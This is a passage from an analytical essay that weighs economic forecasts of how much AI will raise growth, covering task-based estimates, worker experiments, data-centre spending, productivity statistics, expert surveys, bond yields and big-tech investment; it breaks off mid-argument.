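The best-known estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who won a Nobel prize in 2024. He multiplied four numbers:

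**TFP gain over ten years = share of tasks AI could affect × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour share**

Under Hulten's theorem, when one part of the economy gets cheaper to run, productivity rises by the percentage saved multiplied by that part's share of the economy. If a task makes up 5 percent of all costs and becomes 20 percent cheaper, total costs fall by 1 percent.

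In a 2024 paper, Acemoglu assumes that AI could affect about 20 percent of American tasks and that companies could profitably automate 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. He also assumes that AI cuts the labour cost of each automated task by 27 percent and that labour accounts for 57 percent of the value of such work. Multiplying the four percentages gives a productivity gain of about 0.7 percent over ten years, or 0.07 percent a year. Acemoglu then lowered the ten-year total to less than 0.53 percent, because the 27 percent figure came from experiments on tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

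Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other studies' numbers into the same formula and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times as much, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24. They also estimated from past technology booms that AI would add 1.3 points a year if it raised productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it matched the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

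Two estimates from 2023 were higher. Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could do up to a quarter of current work and add just under 1.5 percentage points to annual American productivity growth for ten years. The economists Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed that AI would make knowledge workers 30 percent more productive. Knowledge work is about 60 percent of the economy, so output would rise by 18 percent over ten years. They added another percentage point of growth a year because those workers would also innovate faster.

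The table adds each estimate to ordinary world growth of 3 percent and shows how long the world would then take to match all of history's output. Applying the estimates to the whole world is generous, because most of them are for the United States, which uses more AI than most countries. The first two, however, are for TFP, and companies usually invest more when TFP rises, which would raise output somewhat further.

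| Estimate | Main inputs | Extra growth, in points a year | Years to match history |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none | 0 | 24.0 |
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 20% × 23% × 27% × 57% | 0.07 | 23.9 |
| Aghion and Bunel, 2024 | 60% × 50% × 40% × 57% | 0.68 | 22.6 |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | up to a quarter of work automated | 1.5 | 21.2 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2023 | 60% × 30%, plus faster innovation | 2.8 | 19.3 |

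No choice of inputs could make Acemoglu's formula produce explosive growth. If AI could do every task, automating every task were profitable, and the labour cost of each fell to zero, the first three numbers would all be 1. The gain would be 57 percent over ten years, or less than 5 percent a year. The formula measures how much cheaper today's output would be to produce. It leaves out the possibility of people using the savings to build more machine workers, which could build still more.

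A low result from this method is therefore evidence about AI that helps with some tasks, but it is very little evidence about AGI. Acemoglu seems to agree. In an interview for *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said that really large gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", which he doubts is near.

### Estimates that hold AI still

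Cunningham compiled 14 estimates published between March 2023 and September 2025. Twelve put AI's contribution to growth below 3 percentage points a year. The other two were 18 points, from Korinek and Suh, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE simulation. In both models, AI goes on to automate most or all work.

The assumptions in the compilation explain much of this gap, because many of the low estimates assume AI stays at roughly the ability or cost it had when they were made. Goldman Sachs capped AI at level 4 on a seven-point scale of task difficulty and left out outdoor and physical work. An IMF study of Europe reused Acemoglu's figures for exposure, adoption and savings.

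Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, software that recognises what is in an image. It is the share of such tasks that American firms could profitably automate at the costs of the time. Aghion and Bunel point out that using it in a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI gets no cheaper for a decade. The share would reach about half in ten years if costs fell by 22 percent a year, and about 80 percent if they fell by 50 percent a year. Epoch AI's estimate of a 13-fold fall in price each year is a drop of 92 percent, much faster than either.

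Economists have since updated some of these estimates. In the Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), the saving on each task grows from about 25 to 40 percent over several decades, but companies automate only 23 percent of the exposed tasks, resulting in a gain of 1.5 percent by 2035. Acemoglu has barely changed his estimate. In June 2026 he expected a TFP gain of about 0.55 percent over ten years, with AI profitably taking over about 5 percent of tasks.

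According to *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog that compares the two estimates, Anthropic used nearly the same share of tasks and the same labour share as Acemoglu but took the time saved on each task from records of how people use Claude. It got a very different answer of 1.8 points a year, or between 0.7 and 1.2 after adjustments. People choose to give Claude the tasks it is good at, so the time saved on those tasks probably overstates what it would save on others. Anthropic also sells Claude, so it has an interest in a high estimate. Even at 1.8 points a year, the world would match history's output only about three years sooner.

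Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London reached a similar figure by a different method, starting from how much companies invest in software, data and research. According to the abstract of his 2026 talk, published by MS2Discovery, a research institute in Canada, AI will add as much as 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

### Experiments on workers

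The estimates of cost savings in these formulas come mostly from experiments that compare people working with and without AI. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents who had the assistant became 14 percent more productive in the first month and about 25 percent more productive after three months. This was not a randomised trial, because the employer decided who got the assistant first, but the agents still waiting for it were a fairly good comparison group.

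Cui and colleagues later ran three better-controlled, randomised trials with 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Those given an AI coding assistant completed about 26 percent more tasks. *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a note by Federal Reserve economists (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), cites this work and the customer-support study as examples of a consistent finding that AI raises productivity on individual tasks.

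METR found an exception in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. With AI they took 19 percent longer, although they believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. METR later repeated the experiment with newer tools, and programmers from the first group seemed to be about 18 percent faster with AI. The margin of error was wide enough to include no effect, partly because many of them held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. That reluctance will make good experiments harder to run as the tools improve.

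A percentage gain on one task produces a much smaller percentage gain in GDP. In an early trial, programmers finished a small, well-defined job in 56 percent less time with AI. Suppose a programmer spends 30 percent of the week writing code and saves 56 percent of that time. This frees about 17 percent of the week, since meetings, testing and working out what the customer wants take as long as before. If programmers earn 2 percent of all wages, and wages are 60 percent of national income, the saving is worth about 0.2 percent of output. Output rises by that much only if the programmers use the freed time for something equally valuable.

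Soto and colleagues add that fitting AI into a company's systems costs money, and that the next step in the process may not be able to handle the extra work. For example, if programmers write more code than their colleagues can review, some of the code is held up. Rinehart (2026) testified to the United States Senate that when people use AI for tasks it isn't good at, the quality of their work can stagnate or get worse.

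Some gains may also be missing from the statistics. Statisticians often estimate the output of services from revenue, so unless they measure prices well, they can mistake a fall in prices for a fall in output.

### Spending on AI and growth from using it

GDP counts a data centre as output when companies build it, whether or not anyone later makes good use of its chips. A construction boom can therefore raise growth before AI has made anybody more productive, so economists have to separate the effect of construction from the effect of using AI.

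American real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted all year, and the actual rise over the three months was about 1.1 percent. The second-quarter rate was 2.2 percent. The first estimate for the third quarter had been 3.4 percent, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the increase to consumer spending and to business investment driven by AI. In that first estimate, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent and investment in software at 9.6 percent, according to the Associated Press report *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (Wiseman, 2026).

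Much of that equipment is imported, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP because another country produced them. In *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026), the economist Menzie Chinn finds that AI-related investment added about as much to third-quarter growth as AI-related imports subtracted.

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main model of the American economy to estimate what GDP would have been without the AI boom. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. By the third quarter, this spending was 1.3 percent of GDP above its earlier trend. Assuming that three-quarters of the extra equipment and construction came from abroad, Furman found that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total. AI shares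 have also risen, making their owners feel richer and spend more. Including this effect brings the total to 0.6 percent.

Furman left out gains from using AI, which he thinks are starting to appear but are "debatable and not large". He also warns that his estimate comes from a single model. His figure of 0.6 percent is about $200 billion a year, or roughly 14 hours of world output. The AI-only version of the claim requires 35 years of world output.

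Other economists get larger numbers. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, estimates that AI investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent American growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). In Furman's figures, the entire rise in data-centre spending since mid-2024 is 1.3 percent of GDP before subtracting imports, so Slok is probably including other kinds of investment, imported equipment, or both.

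Imports matter less for the world as a whole. A chip that Taiwan makes for a data centre in Texas adds nothing to American GDP but is still part of world output. The $840 billion is about 0.7 percent of world output, but some of this money would otherwise have gone into other things. Furman notes that the rest of American private investment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, and that factory construction fell by 22 percent in the past year.

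Spending on data centres also adds to growth only while its share of GDP is rising. If it stays at 2.5 percent of GDP, for example, it grows no faster than the rest of the economy. In Furman's simulation, GDP is about 0.45 percent higher in 2028 if spending stays at the share of GDP it is due to reach by the end of 2026. If the building boom ends and AI stocks lose their gains, growth falls by about half a percentage point in the first year. So the data centres will matter to the claim mainly through what people use them for.

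### What productivity figures show

Growth from using AI should appear as more output per hour of work. In American businesses outside farming, output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The first estimate, published a month earlier, was 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Because revisions can be this large, one quarter's figure is weak evidence for any theory.

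Productivity rose by 2.4 percent over the year to the third quarter. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019. This is a clear improvement, but it only brings growth back to its average of 2.2 percent since 1947.

Brynjolfsson thinks AI is already part of the reason. In February 2026, the government cut its estimate of US jobs gained in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output had kept growing well. He calculated that productivity had risen by about 2.7 percent that year, nearly double the average of the past decade, as Fortune (2026) reported. He argues that companies first spend years reorganising around a new technology, which takes effort and produces little that statisticians can measure, and the gains come later. He believes American companies are now starting to see those gains. Imas, in *What is the impact of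 AI on productivity?*, had earlier found no sign of AI in the national figures but changed his mind in March 2026 after the revisions.

The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* responds that the data are noisy and that the growth may come from building AI infrastructure. It adds that Brynjolfsson co-founded an AI consulting firm. The timing is a bigger problem for his argument. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that the pickup in productivity mostly began before generative AI had spread, and that AI's effect on overall productivity appears small so far, but they expect large and lasting effects later.

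If AI were responsible, productivity growth should also have sped up most in the industries that use it most. Soto and colleagues compared three groups of industries, from those highly exposed to AI, such as finance and information, to less exposed ones, such as construction and hotels. Productivity grew faster in the more exposed industries, but the trend in each group had changed little over time.

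Even if AI caused the whole difference between 1.5 percent and the latest 2.4 percent, and the entire world gained as much, world growth would rise from 3 to 3.9 percent a year. The world would then take about 22 years, instead of 24, to match the output of all previous history. For the claim to come true soon, the effect of using AI would have to become many times larger than anything in the statistics so far.

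### A trillion dollars of revenue

AI revenue is growing much faster than productivity, and some investors extrapolate from that growth. Aschenbrenner's letter to his investors, dated 24 November 2026 and more than 160 pages long, forecasts AI revenue of over $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that his fund is betting on Anthropic, so he would profit if others believed the forecast. The fund lost 65 percent in the third quarter but was still up 88.5 percent for the year through September, so it had grown more than fivefold by the end of June. These figures suggest very large bets more than they show skill or a lack of it.

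Whether $1 trillion is plausible depends on what counts as AI revenue. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI GDP was about $250 billion in 2025 and had grown about 26-fold in a year after adjusting for a 94 percent fall in prices. Without that adjustment, it grew by about 60 percent. The 60 percent figure is rough, because it would be about 80 percent if prices had fallen by 93 percent and about 30 percent if they had fallen by 95 percent. Spending would have to grow by about 74 percent a year to get from $250 billion in mid-2025 to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. At 60 percent a year, it would reach about $810 billion.

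Aschenbrenner's forecast is optimistic but close to the recent pace if it covers everything customers spend on AI, and much bolder if it covers only the revenue of the companies that make the models. If those companies' combined revenue were running at $200 billion a year at the end of 2026, for example, it would have to grow fivefold in 2027.

If the forecast comes true, AI revenue of $1 trillion a year would equal about 0.8 percent of this year's world output of $126 trillion. At that rate, it would take 4,400 years to match the total output of human history, which is about $4,400 trillion. Revenue also counts some output twice.

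The forecast matters for the claim only if the growth continues. If revenue tripled every year after 2027, it would pass present world output in the spring of 2032. But customers can't spend more on AI than they earn, so before then either revenue growth would slow or AI would have to make people and companies several times richer. Extrapolating revenue that far therefore assumes the explosive growth in output that it is supposed to predict.

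### How long technology takes to spread

New technologies have usually taken decades to affect productivity. At first, factory owners who bought electric motors kept the layout of the old water-powered mills, in which one long rotating shaft drove every machine. Aghion and Bunel explain that the gains came only in the 1910s, about 30 years after the invention, when each machine got its own small motor and owners could arrange the machines as an assembly line. Goldman Sachs found that productivity booms have tended to start about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted the technology.

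Survey estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data indicating that about 18 percent of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries at about the same time, in which 69 percent said their businesses used it. Firm size may explain part of the gap, since larger firms are more likely to use AI and most firms are small.

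How much a business uses AI matters more than whether it uses AI at all. For *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at typical American firms and found adoption "widespread but shallow". Measured productivity had risen less than the executives reported.

Cunningham considers this objection in his essay on taking AGI literally. He supposes that AGI doubles potential output every year, where potential output is what the economy could produce if everyone used the technology fully. He also supposes that actual output closes 3.5 percent of the gap each year. At that rate, closing half the gap would take 20 years if potential output stayed fixed. He regards this rate as a very conservative reading of research on how technologies spread.

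The target is not fixed, however. After five years potential output is 32 times its starting level, and a small part of such an enormous gap is a lot of output. If the gap closes continuously, the result is:

**actual output after t years = (2^t + 20 × 2^(−t/20)) ÷ 21**

| Years from the start | Potential output | Actual output | Growth over the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 1.5% |
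| 3 | 8 | 1.24 | 15% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.3 | 46% |
| 8 | 256 | 12.9 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 49 | 97% |

Output is about 2.3 times its starting level after five years and still accelerating. Cunningham says it would roughly double every year from then on, but it reaches that rate a few years later than that. In the long run, actual output settles at one twenty-first of potential output, which is only about 4.4 years behind because potential output doubles every year. The world would match all of history's output in 8.7 years, compared with 4.7 if it adopted AGI instantly.

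The reply works only if potential output doubles every year from the start. In Cunningham's example with 100 million AI workers, growth took about a decade to get near that pace because capital had to catch up. His lag would add to that delay. The reply also assumes that AGI already exists, so it doesn't help forecast what today's AI will do by 2030.

The formula makes a stronger assumption about how businesses adopt AI. Each year, 3.5 percent of them rebuild themselves around the latest AI and then stay as they are until their next turn. A business whose turn comes in the fifth year goes from 1 unit of output to 32 in a single step. By then only 16 percent of businesses have rebuilt themselves, yet they produce nearly two-thirds of all output. Each of them would need enough machines, electricity and customers for a 32-fold expansion.

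A more cautious assumption is that businesses close 3.5 percent of the gap measured in doublings. If potential output is five doublings ahead, actual output rises by 0.175 of a doubling that year, or about 13 percent. Closing 3.5 percent of the same gap measured in units of output would more than double actual output. Under the cautious assumption, output is a third higher after five years and about three times higher after ten. Growth still becomes explosive, but not within "a few years", and the world needs about 14 years to match history's total.

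Neither version can be tested against history, because nobody has seen a technology whose potential doubled every year. AGI might also spread faster than either version allows. Much of the delay with electricity arose because people had to work out how to reorganise a factory. An AI that can do any job could work that out and then help to run the new factory, though the machines would still take time to arrive.

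## What economists, forecasters and financial markets expect

No economy has yet adopted machines that can do any job, so every forecast of the effects depends partly on judgment. Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers from the Forecasting Research Institute, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and several universities ran an unusually detailed survey of such judgments. They asked for overall forecasts of American growth and for forecasts of what would follow if AI advanced at a stated pace. The Marginal Revolution post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* predicted that the results would be the best set of estimates for some time.

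### Five groups and three scenarios

The final sample had 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took about eight hours. The researchers paid the experts $100 an hour, but only about 3 percent of the 4,866 experts they invited finished it. Of the 69 economists, 43 study growth and technology in general, 24 study AI, and two are in a category for prominent economists, such as Nobel laureates.

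The researchers described three levels of ability that AI might reach by the end of 2030 and asked how likely each was. AI counted as having an ability only if it could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios did not specify how widely people would use AI.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Chance, according to economists | Their median growth forecast for 2025–29 |
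|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Does half of freelance programming jobs that take an expert a day; unloads dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| Moderate | Does almost all such jobs that take five days; drives anywhere people can | 47.4% | 2.6% |
| Rapid | Surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks; cuts years of research to months or days; helps in any home or factory | 14.0% | 3.3% |

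Every group thought the rapid scenario the least likely. Superforecasters gave it 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent.

When economists took all the possibilities into account, their median forecast was growth of 2.5 percent a year, both for 2025–29 and for 2045–49. The other groups gave 2.4 or 2.5 percent for the first period and between 2.5 and 3.0 percent for the second. Most official and private forecasters expect less. Eight of the nine comparison forecasts put growth in 2025–29 at 1.9 to 2.1 percent, and the two that reached the late 2040s put it at 1.3 and 1.6 percent. So the economists expect AI to add about half a percentage point a year to growth at first, and more later.

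The rapid scenario raised the economists' growth forecast for 2045–49 only to 3.5 percent. Superforecasters forecast 4.0 percent, the public 4.5, and the AI experts (the company and policy groups together) 5.3. The economists also gave ranges, which ran from 1.0 to 7.0 percent for the median respondent. About half of them therefore saw no more than a one in ten chance of growth above 7 percent, at least fifteen years after machines had overtaken people at most tasks in this scenario.

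### The dispute over 3.5 percent

Cunningham finds the economists' forecast hard to believe. The rapid scenario is close to his definition of AGI and describes 2030, which leaves another 20 years for AI to improve. Yet the economists thought it would add only about 1.5 percentage points a year compared with the slow scenario. He calculates that output would end up roughly doubling every year.

In their written reasons, economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption, as with electricity, cars and personal computers. Some mentioned slow construction and shortages of energy and chips. Others expected trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration to cancel some of the gains. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has. A few worried that rapid progress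 would bring unrest, war or human extinction, or that enough people would stop working to hurt GDP.

Some of these reasons fit the forecast for 2025–29 much better than the one for 2045–49. Most of the first period comes before the scenario has fully arrived, and a power plant that opens in 2034 can supply power in 2045 but not in 2029. An ageing population is also an odd reason to expect slow growth in a scenario where robots can work in any factory.

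Cunningham had heard another defence, that a moderate forecast averages the possibilities that AGI will raise or lower GDP. He replies that economists who believed this would have given much wider ranges, with a worse bad case under rapid progress. Their bad case was in fact slightly better: for 2025–29, the median economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth below 1.2 percent in the rapid scenario, compared with 1.0 percent overall. This is a good reply, but economists might still have feared a disaster with, say, a 5 percent chance, since that would barely change the one-in-ten figure.

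The wording of the scenario offers the best defence of the economists. AI surpasses people at *most* tasks, so the remaining ones could still be bottlenecks. It also only has to be as cheap as a person. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, machine workers that cost $150,000 each to build would produce only 6 percent growth a year, before subtracting wear. With wear and interest included, such a machine might well cost as much per year as an ordinary employee. But the cost argument also weakens with time, since it holds only if machines that matched human cost in 2030 are little cheaper by 2045. If the respondents took the scenario at face value, 3.5 percent growth looks too low for the late 2040s.

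The respondents with the highest forecasts for growth by 2030 expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh anything slowing the economy. Some doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure, because it's unclear whether it would include industry in space, or because the United States might no longer exist.

The researchers also used their data to challenge Cunningham's 2025 claim that economists disagree mainly about how capable AI will become and much less about what capable AI would do. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for about 84 percent of the total variation in their growth forecasts for 2025–29. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1 percent, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3 percent.

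That last number has to be small if economists expect growth to be about the same in every scenario. Suppose one economist gives the rapid scenario a 7 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent, and both think it would add one percentage point to growth. Their overall forecasts then differ by 0.13 points. If both thought it would add 27 points, their forecasts would differ by 3.5 points, and the same disagreement about capabilities would look much larger. The researchers also capped growth at 10 percent a year when they pooled the forecasts, so an expert who expected 30 percent counted as expecting 10.

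Still, they are right about the main point, and Cunningham's complaint about the survey supports their case. He and the economists have nearly the same AI systems in mind but forecast very different growth, so their disagreement is about economics.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents a model built for the Anthropic Institute, with modest, substantial and extreme scenarios for 2026 to 2030. The model calculates some of what survey respondents have to work out in their heads. Its productivity gain is roughly what Acemoglu's method of adding up tasks would give: the labour share multiplied by the share of tasks AI can do, the share of that work people give it, and the gain on each task.

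In the extreme scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14 percent. (The 0.8 is the logarithm of a 2.2-fold rise in productivity on those tasks.) The full simulation gives 13.4 percent. Higher productivity attracts investment, so the economy ends up with 56 percent more capital and 32 percent higher GDP than it would have had without AI. Rising unemployment offsets some of the gain.

| By 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
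|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks AI can do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work people give it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the latest year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the first four rows, Korinek and colleagues start from estimates for mid-2026, when AI does about 1.4 percent of all tasks, and assume values for 2030. They state that the scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. The 15.4 percent is the growth that follows if AI's share of tasks rises about 20-fold in three and a half years, not evidence that growth will reach that rate.

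The model also gives little information about the 2030s. Growth is so fast in 2030 because AI is spreading quickly through office work and other cognitive jobs, which employ 62 percent of American workers. Once AI had spread through all of them, most of that boost would end unless robots took over physical work too. The model leaves out robots, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It also leaves out the feedback from AI research to better automation, so it can't produce explosive growth driven by research.

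The result also depends on how easily companies can get more capital, such as machines. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 21 percent higher than without AI if capital is hard to expand, and 43 percent higher if investors will supply any amount of it at the usual return.

Anthropic has an interest in the larger numbers, and two of the paper's five writers, Korinek and Peter McCrory, work for it. But Charles Jones has spent years explaining why bottlenecks should keep growth slow, and the paper doesn't always use the number that would suit Anthropic best. The model starts from a productivity gain about a quarter as large, in logarithms, as the one estimated from conversations with Claude. The paper also includes a scenario in which nearly one in five office and professional workers is unemployed, which isn't an obvious way to promote AI.

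For the paper, researchers surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would be able to do various tasks, how much people would use it and how much time it would save, but not about GDP. They put each person's answers into the model to calculate growth in 2030. The median result was 5.3 percent, and the middle half of results ranged from about 3 to 10 percent. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for a growth forecast directly, the median was 2.4 percent.

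The two numbers aren't strictly comparable, because one is for a single year and the other is a five-year average. Also, only 3,259 people answered every question Korinek and colleagues needed. But the gap suggests that people can believe in very capable AI without working out how it would affect GDP. Economists may do the same, although they have better reasons to doubt that a model captures everything.

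### From a tenth of a point to thirty points

*The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), by Anton Shenk in AI Frontiers, collects the whole range of published forecasts. In the lowest, AI adds about 0.1 percentage points a year to growth over the next decade, and in the highest it adds 30. Shenk applies all the rates to the American economy, although some forecasts were for other countries or the whole world, and finds that the gap between the lowest and highest approaches a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

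A quadrillion is 1,000 trillion, and it must be the total for the decade, since ten years of 30 percent growth would raise annual American output to only a little over $400 trillion. Shenk says it exceeds ten years of current world output, but at market exchange rates it's closer to eight. The article also understates the disagreement between Korinek and Acemoglu. It calls Korinek's 18 percent growth 25 times Acemoglu's 0.71 percent, but Acemoglu's figure covers ten years and Korinek's covers one. Per year, the ratio is about 250.

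Shenk traces the spread in forecasts to three questions. The first is which tasks AI can learn to do. Acemoglu divides tasks into easy ones, where anyone can see whether the work is right, and hard ones, such as diagnosing a cough or hiring the right person, where AI has no clear measure of success to learn from. Korinek thinks difficulty varies continuously and that AI will keep mastering harder tasks. The second question is how quickly people will adopt AI. Economists at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, expect licensing, liability and regulation to slow adoption, while Goldman Sachs expects financial incentives to overcome these obstacles. The third is whether AI can produce new ideas by itself or will only help people find them.

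The article suggests ways to check. If AI can do only easy tasks, copywriters' wages should fall while nurses' and teachers' do not. If regulation is the main obstacle, adoption should stall in health care. If AI is automating discovery, research output should start to grow with computing power rather than the number of scientists. In May 2026, Shenk judged that the sceptics were "winning on points". OpenAI's release in October of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts written by one model seems to support the other side, though mathematicians don't have to wait for laboratory experiments or clinical trials.

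The next table shows how long the world would take to match all of history's output under each of the main forecasts, using the earlier estimate that this total equals 35 years of present output. Most of the growth rates are for the United States, so the table assumes the whole world grows that fast from now on.

| Forecast | Growth a year | Years to match history |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, economists overall | 2.5% | 25.2 |
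| The same economists, rapid scenario, 2045–49 | 3.5% | 23.0 |
| AI experts, rapid scenario, 2045–49 | 5.3% | 20.0 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 2.4% | 25.4 |
| Substantial | 5.4% | 19.7 |
| Extreme | 15.4% | 12.0 |
| Highest in AI Frontiers, added to ordinary world growth | 33% | 8.4 |

Under the economists' overall forecast, matching history's output would take longer than the 24 years needed at ordinary world growth, because the American economy normally grows more slowly than the world's. For the rapid scenario, it is fairer to add the 1.5 extra percentage points to the world's usual 3 percent, which gives about 21 years. The extreme scenario would take longer than the table shows, because growth wouldn't reach 15.4 percent until 2030. If the world followed that scenario and then kept growing at the final rate, it would match history's output around 2040.

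### What interest rates should reveal

Some economists prefer to infer expectations from market prices rather than surveys because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong. The most useful price for this purpose is the long-term real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus inflation.

Suppose people learn that they will be ten times richer in ten years. They have little reason to save, since money will be worth much less to them by then, and many will want to borrow and spend some of their future income now. With fewer savers and more borrowers, interest rates must rise. The standard equation is:

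**real interest rate = impatience + γ × growth in consumption per person**

Impatience is how much people prefer having something now to having it next year. The number γ (gamma) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. With that γ, impatience of 1 percent and growth of 2 percent give an interest rate of 3 percent. If growth rose to 20 percent, the interest rate would be 21 percent.

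In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin (who later worked on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey) and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to ask what markets expected from AI. They added that a serious risk of AI killing everyone should also raise interest rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see. They also found that, across countries and periods, higher long-term real rates tended to come before faster growth. Since rates at the time were low, they concluded that markets did not expect AI to cause either very fast growth or human extinction in the next few decades.

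Interest rates are still low by this standard. In May 2026, a 30-year inflation-protected US government bond yielded 2.7 percent a year above inflation. Anyone certain of explosive growth in the 2030s should have found that far too little.

But the argument is much stronger against the idea that investors are certain of rapid growth than against the idea that they give it a modest chance. The table shows the interest rate the equation gives for a 30-year bond, with γ at 1 and impatience at 1 percent. It assumes investors think consumption per person will grow either by 2 percent a year for all 30 years, or by 2 percent a year for the first ten and 20 percent a year for the next twenty.

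| Chance investors give to the boom | 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0% |
| 14% | 3.5% |
| 50% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 9.9% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

If the boom happens, people end up about 67 times richer, and the bond's payment is worth almost nothing to them. The bond's price today therefore depends almost entirely on the future without a boom, and a small chance of a boom barely changes it. The 14 percent chance that economists gave the rapid scenario adds only half a percentage point to the interest rate. Nobody knows to within half a point what that rate would be without AI, because it also depends on government borrowing, central banks and how much people around the world want to save.

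Watching how interest rates change when news about AI arrives avoids part of this problem. In 2025, Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell on average and stayed lower for weeks, though they should have risen if investors had taken the releases as signs of coming explosive growth. Yields fell on ordinary government bonds, inflation-protected ones and company bonds. In a simple version of the theory, this means investors either lowered their forecasts of growth or came to think that extreme outcomes, whether extinction or extraordinary abundance, were less likely.

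This result counts against the view that investors are gradually coming to expect AGI, but the evidence is limited. Two years include a limited number of major releases, other news moves bond yields in the same weeks, and investors learn something from a release only if it differs from what they expected. An impressive model that fell slightly short of expectations could lower yields even if investors remained very optimistic about AI.

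### What the spending on data centres implies

The companies building data centres are making a much more visible bet. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, estimate how much growth would justify that bet.

The Wachters begin with investment by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which totaled $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025. They expect it to reach $755 billion in 2026 and $1,090 billion in 2027, for a total of $2,452 billion from 2024 to 2027. They ask how much more productive AI capital must have become for this spending to break even.

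AI equipment loses about a quarter of its value each year, so if $155 billion was just enough to replace what wore out in 2022, the companies had $620 billion of it. In the model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity, so if productivity is multiplied by x, the companies want $620x billion. In the first year they must spend $620(x − 0.75) billion, because three-quarters of the old capital is still usable. In each of the next three years they must replace a quarter of the new total. Spending over the four years is therefore $620(1.75x − 0.75) billion, which equals $2,452 billion when x is about 2.7.

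On its own, a 2.7-fold rise in productivity adds just 5.4 percent to American GDP by 2030, because the AI sector was only about 3 percent of the economy. The Wachters then suppose a 50 percent chance of another rise of the same size in 2029, and the same chance of one in 2030.

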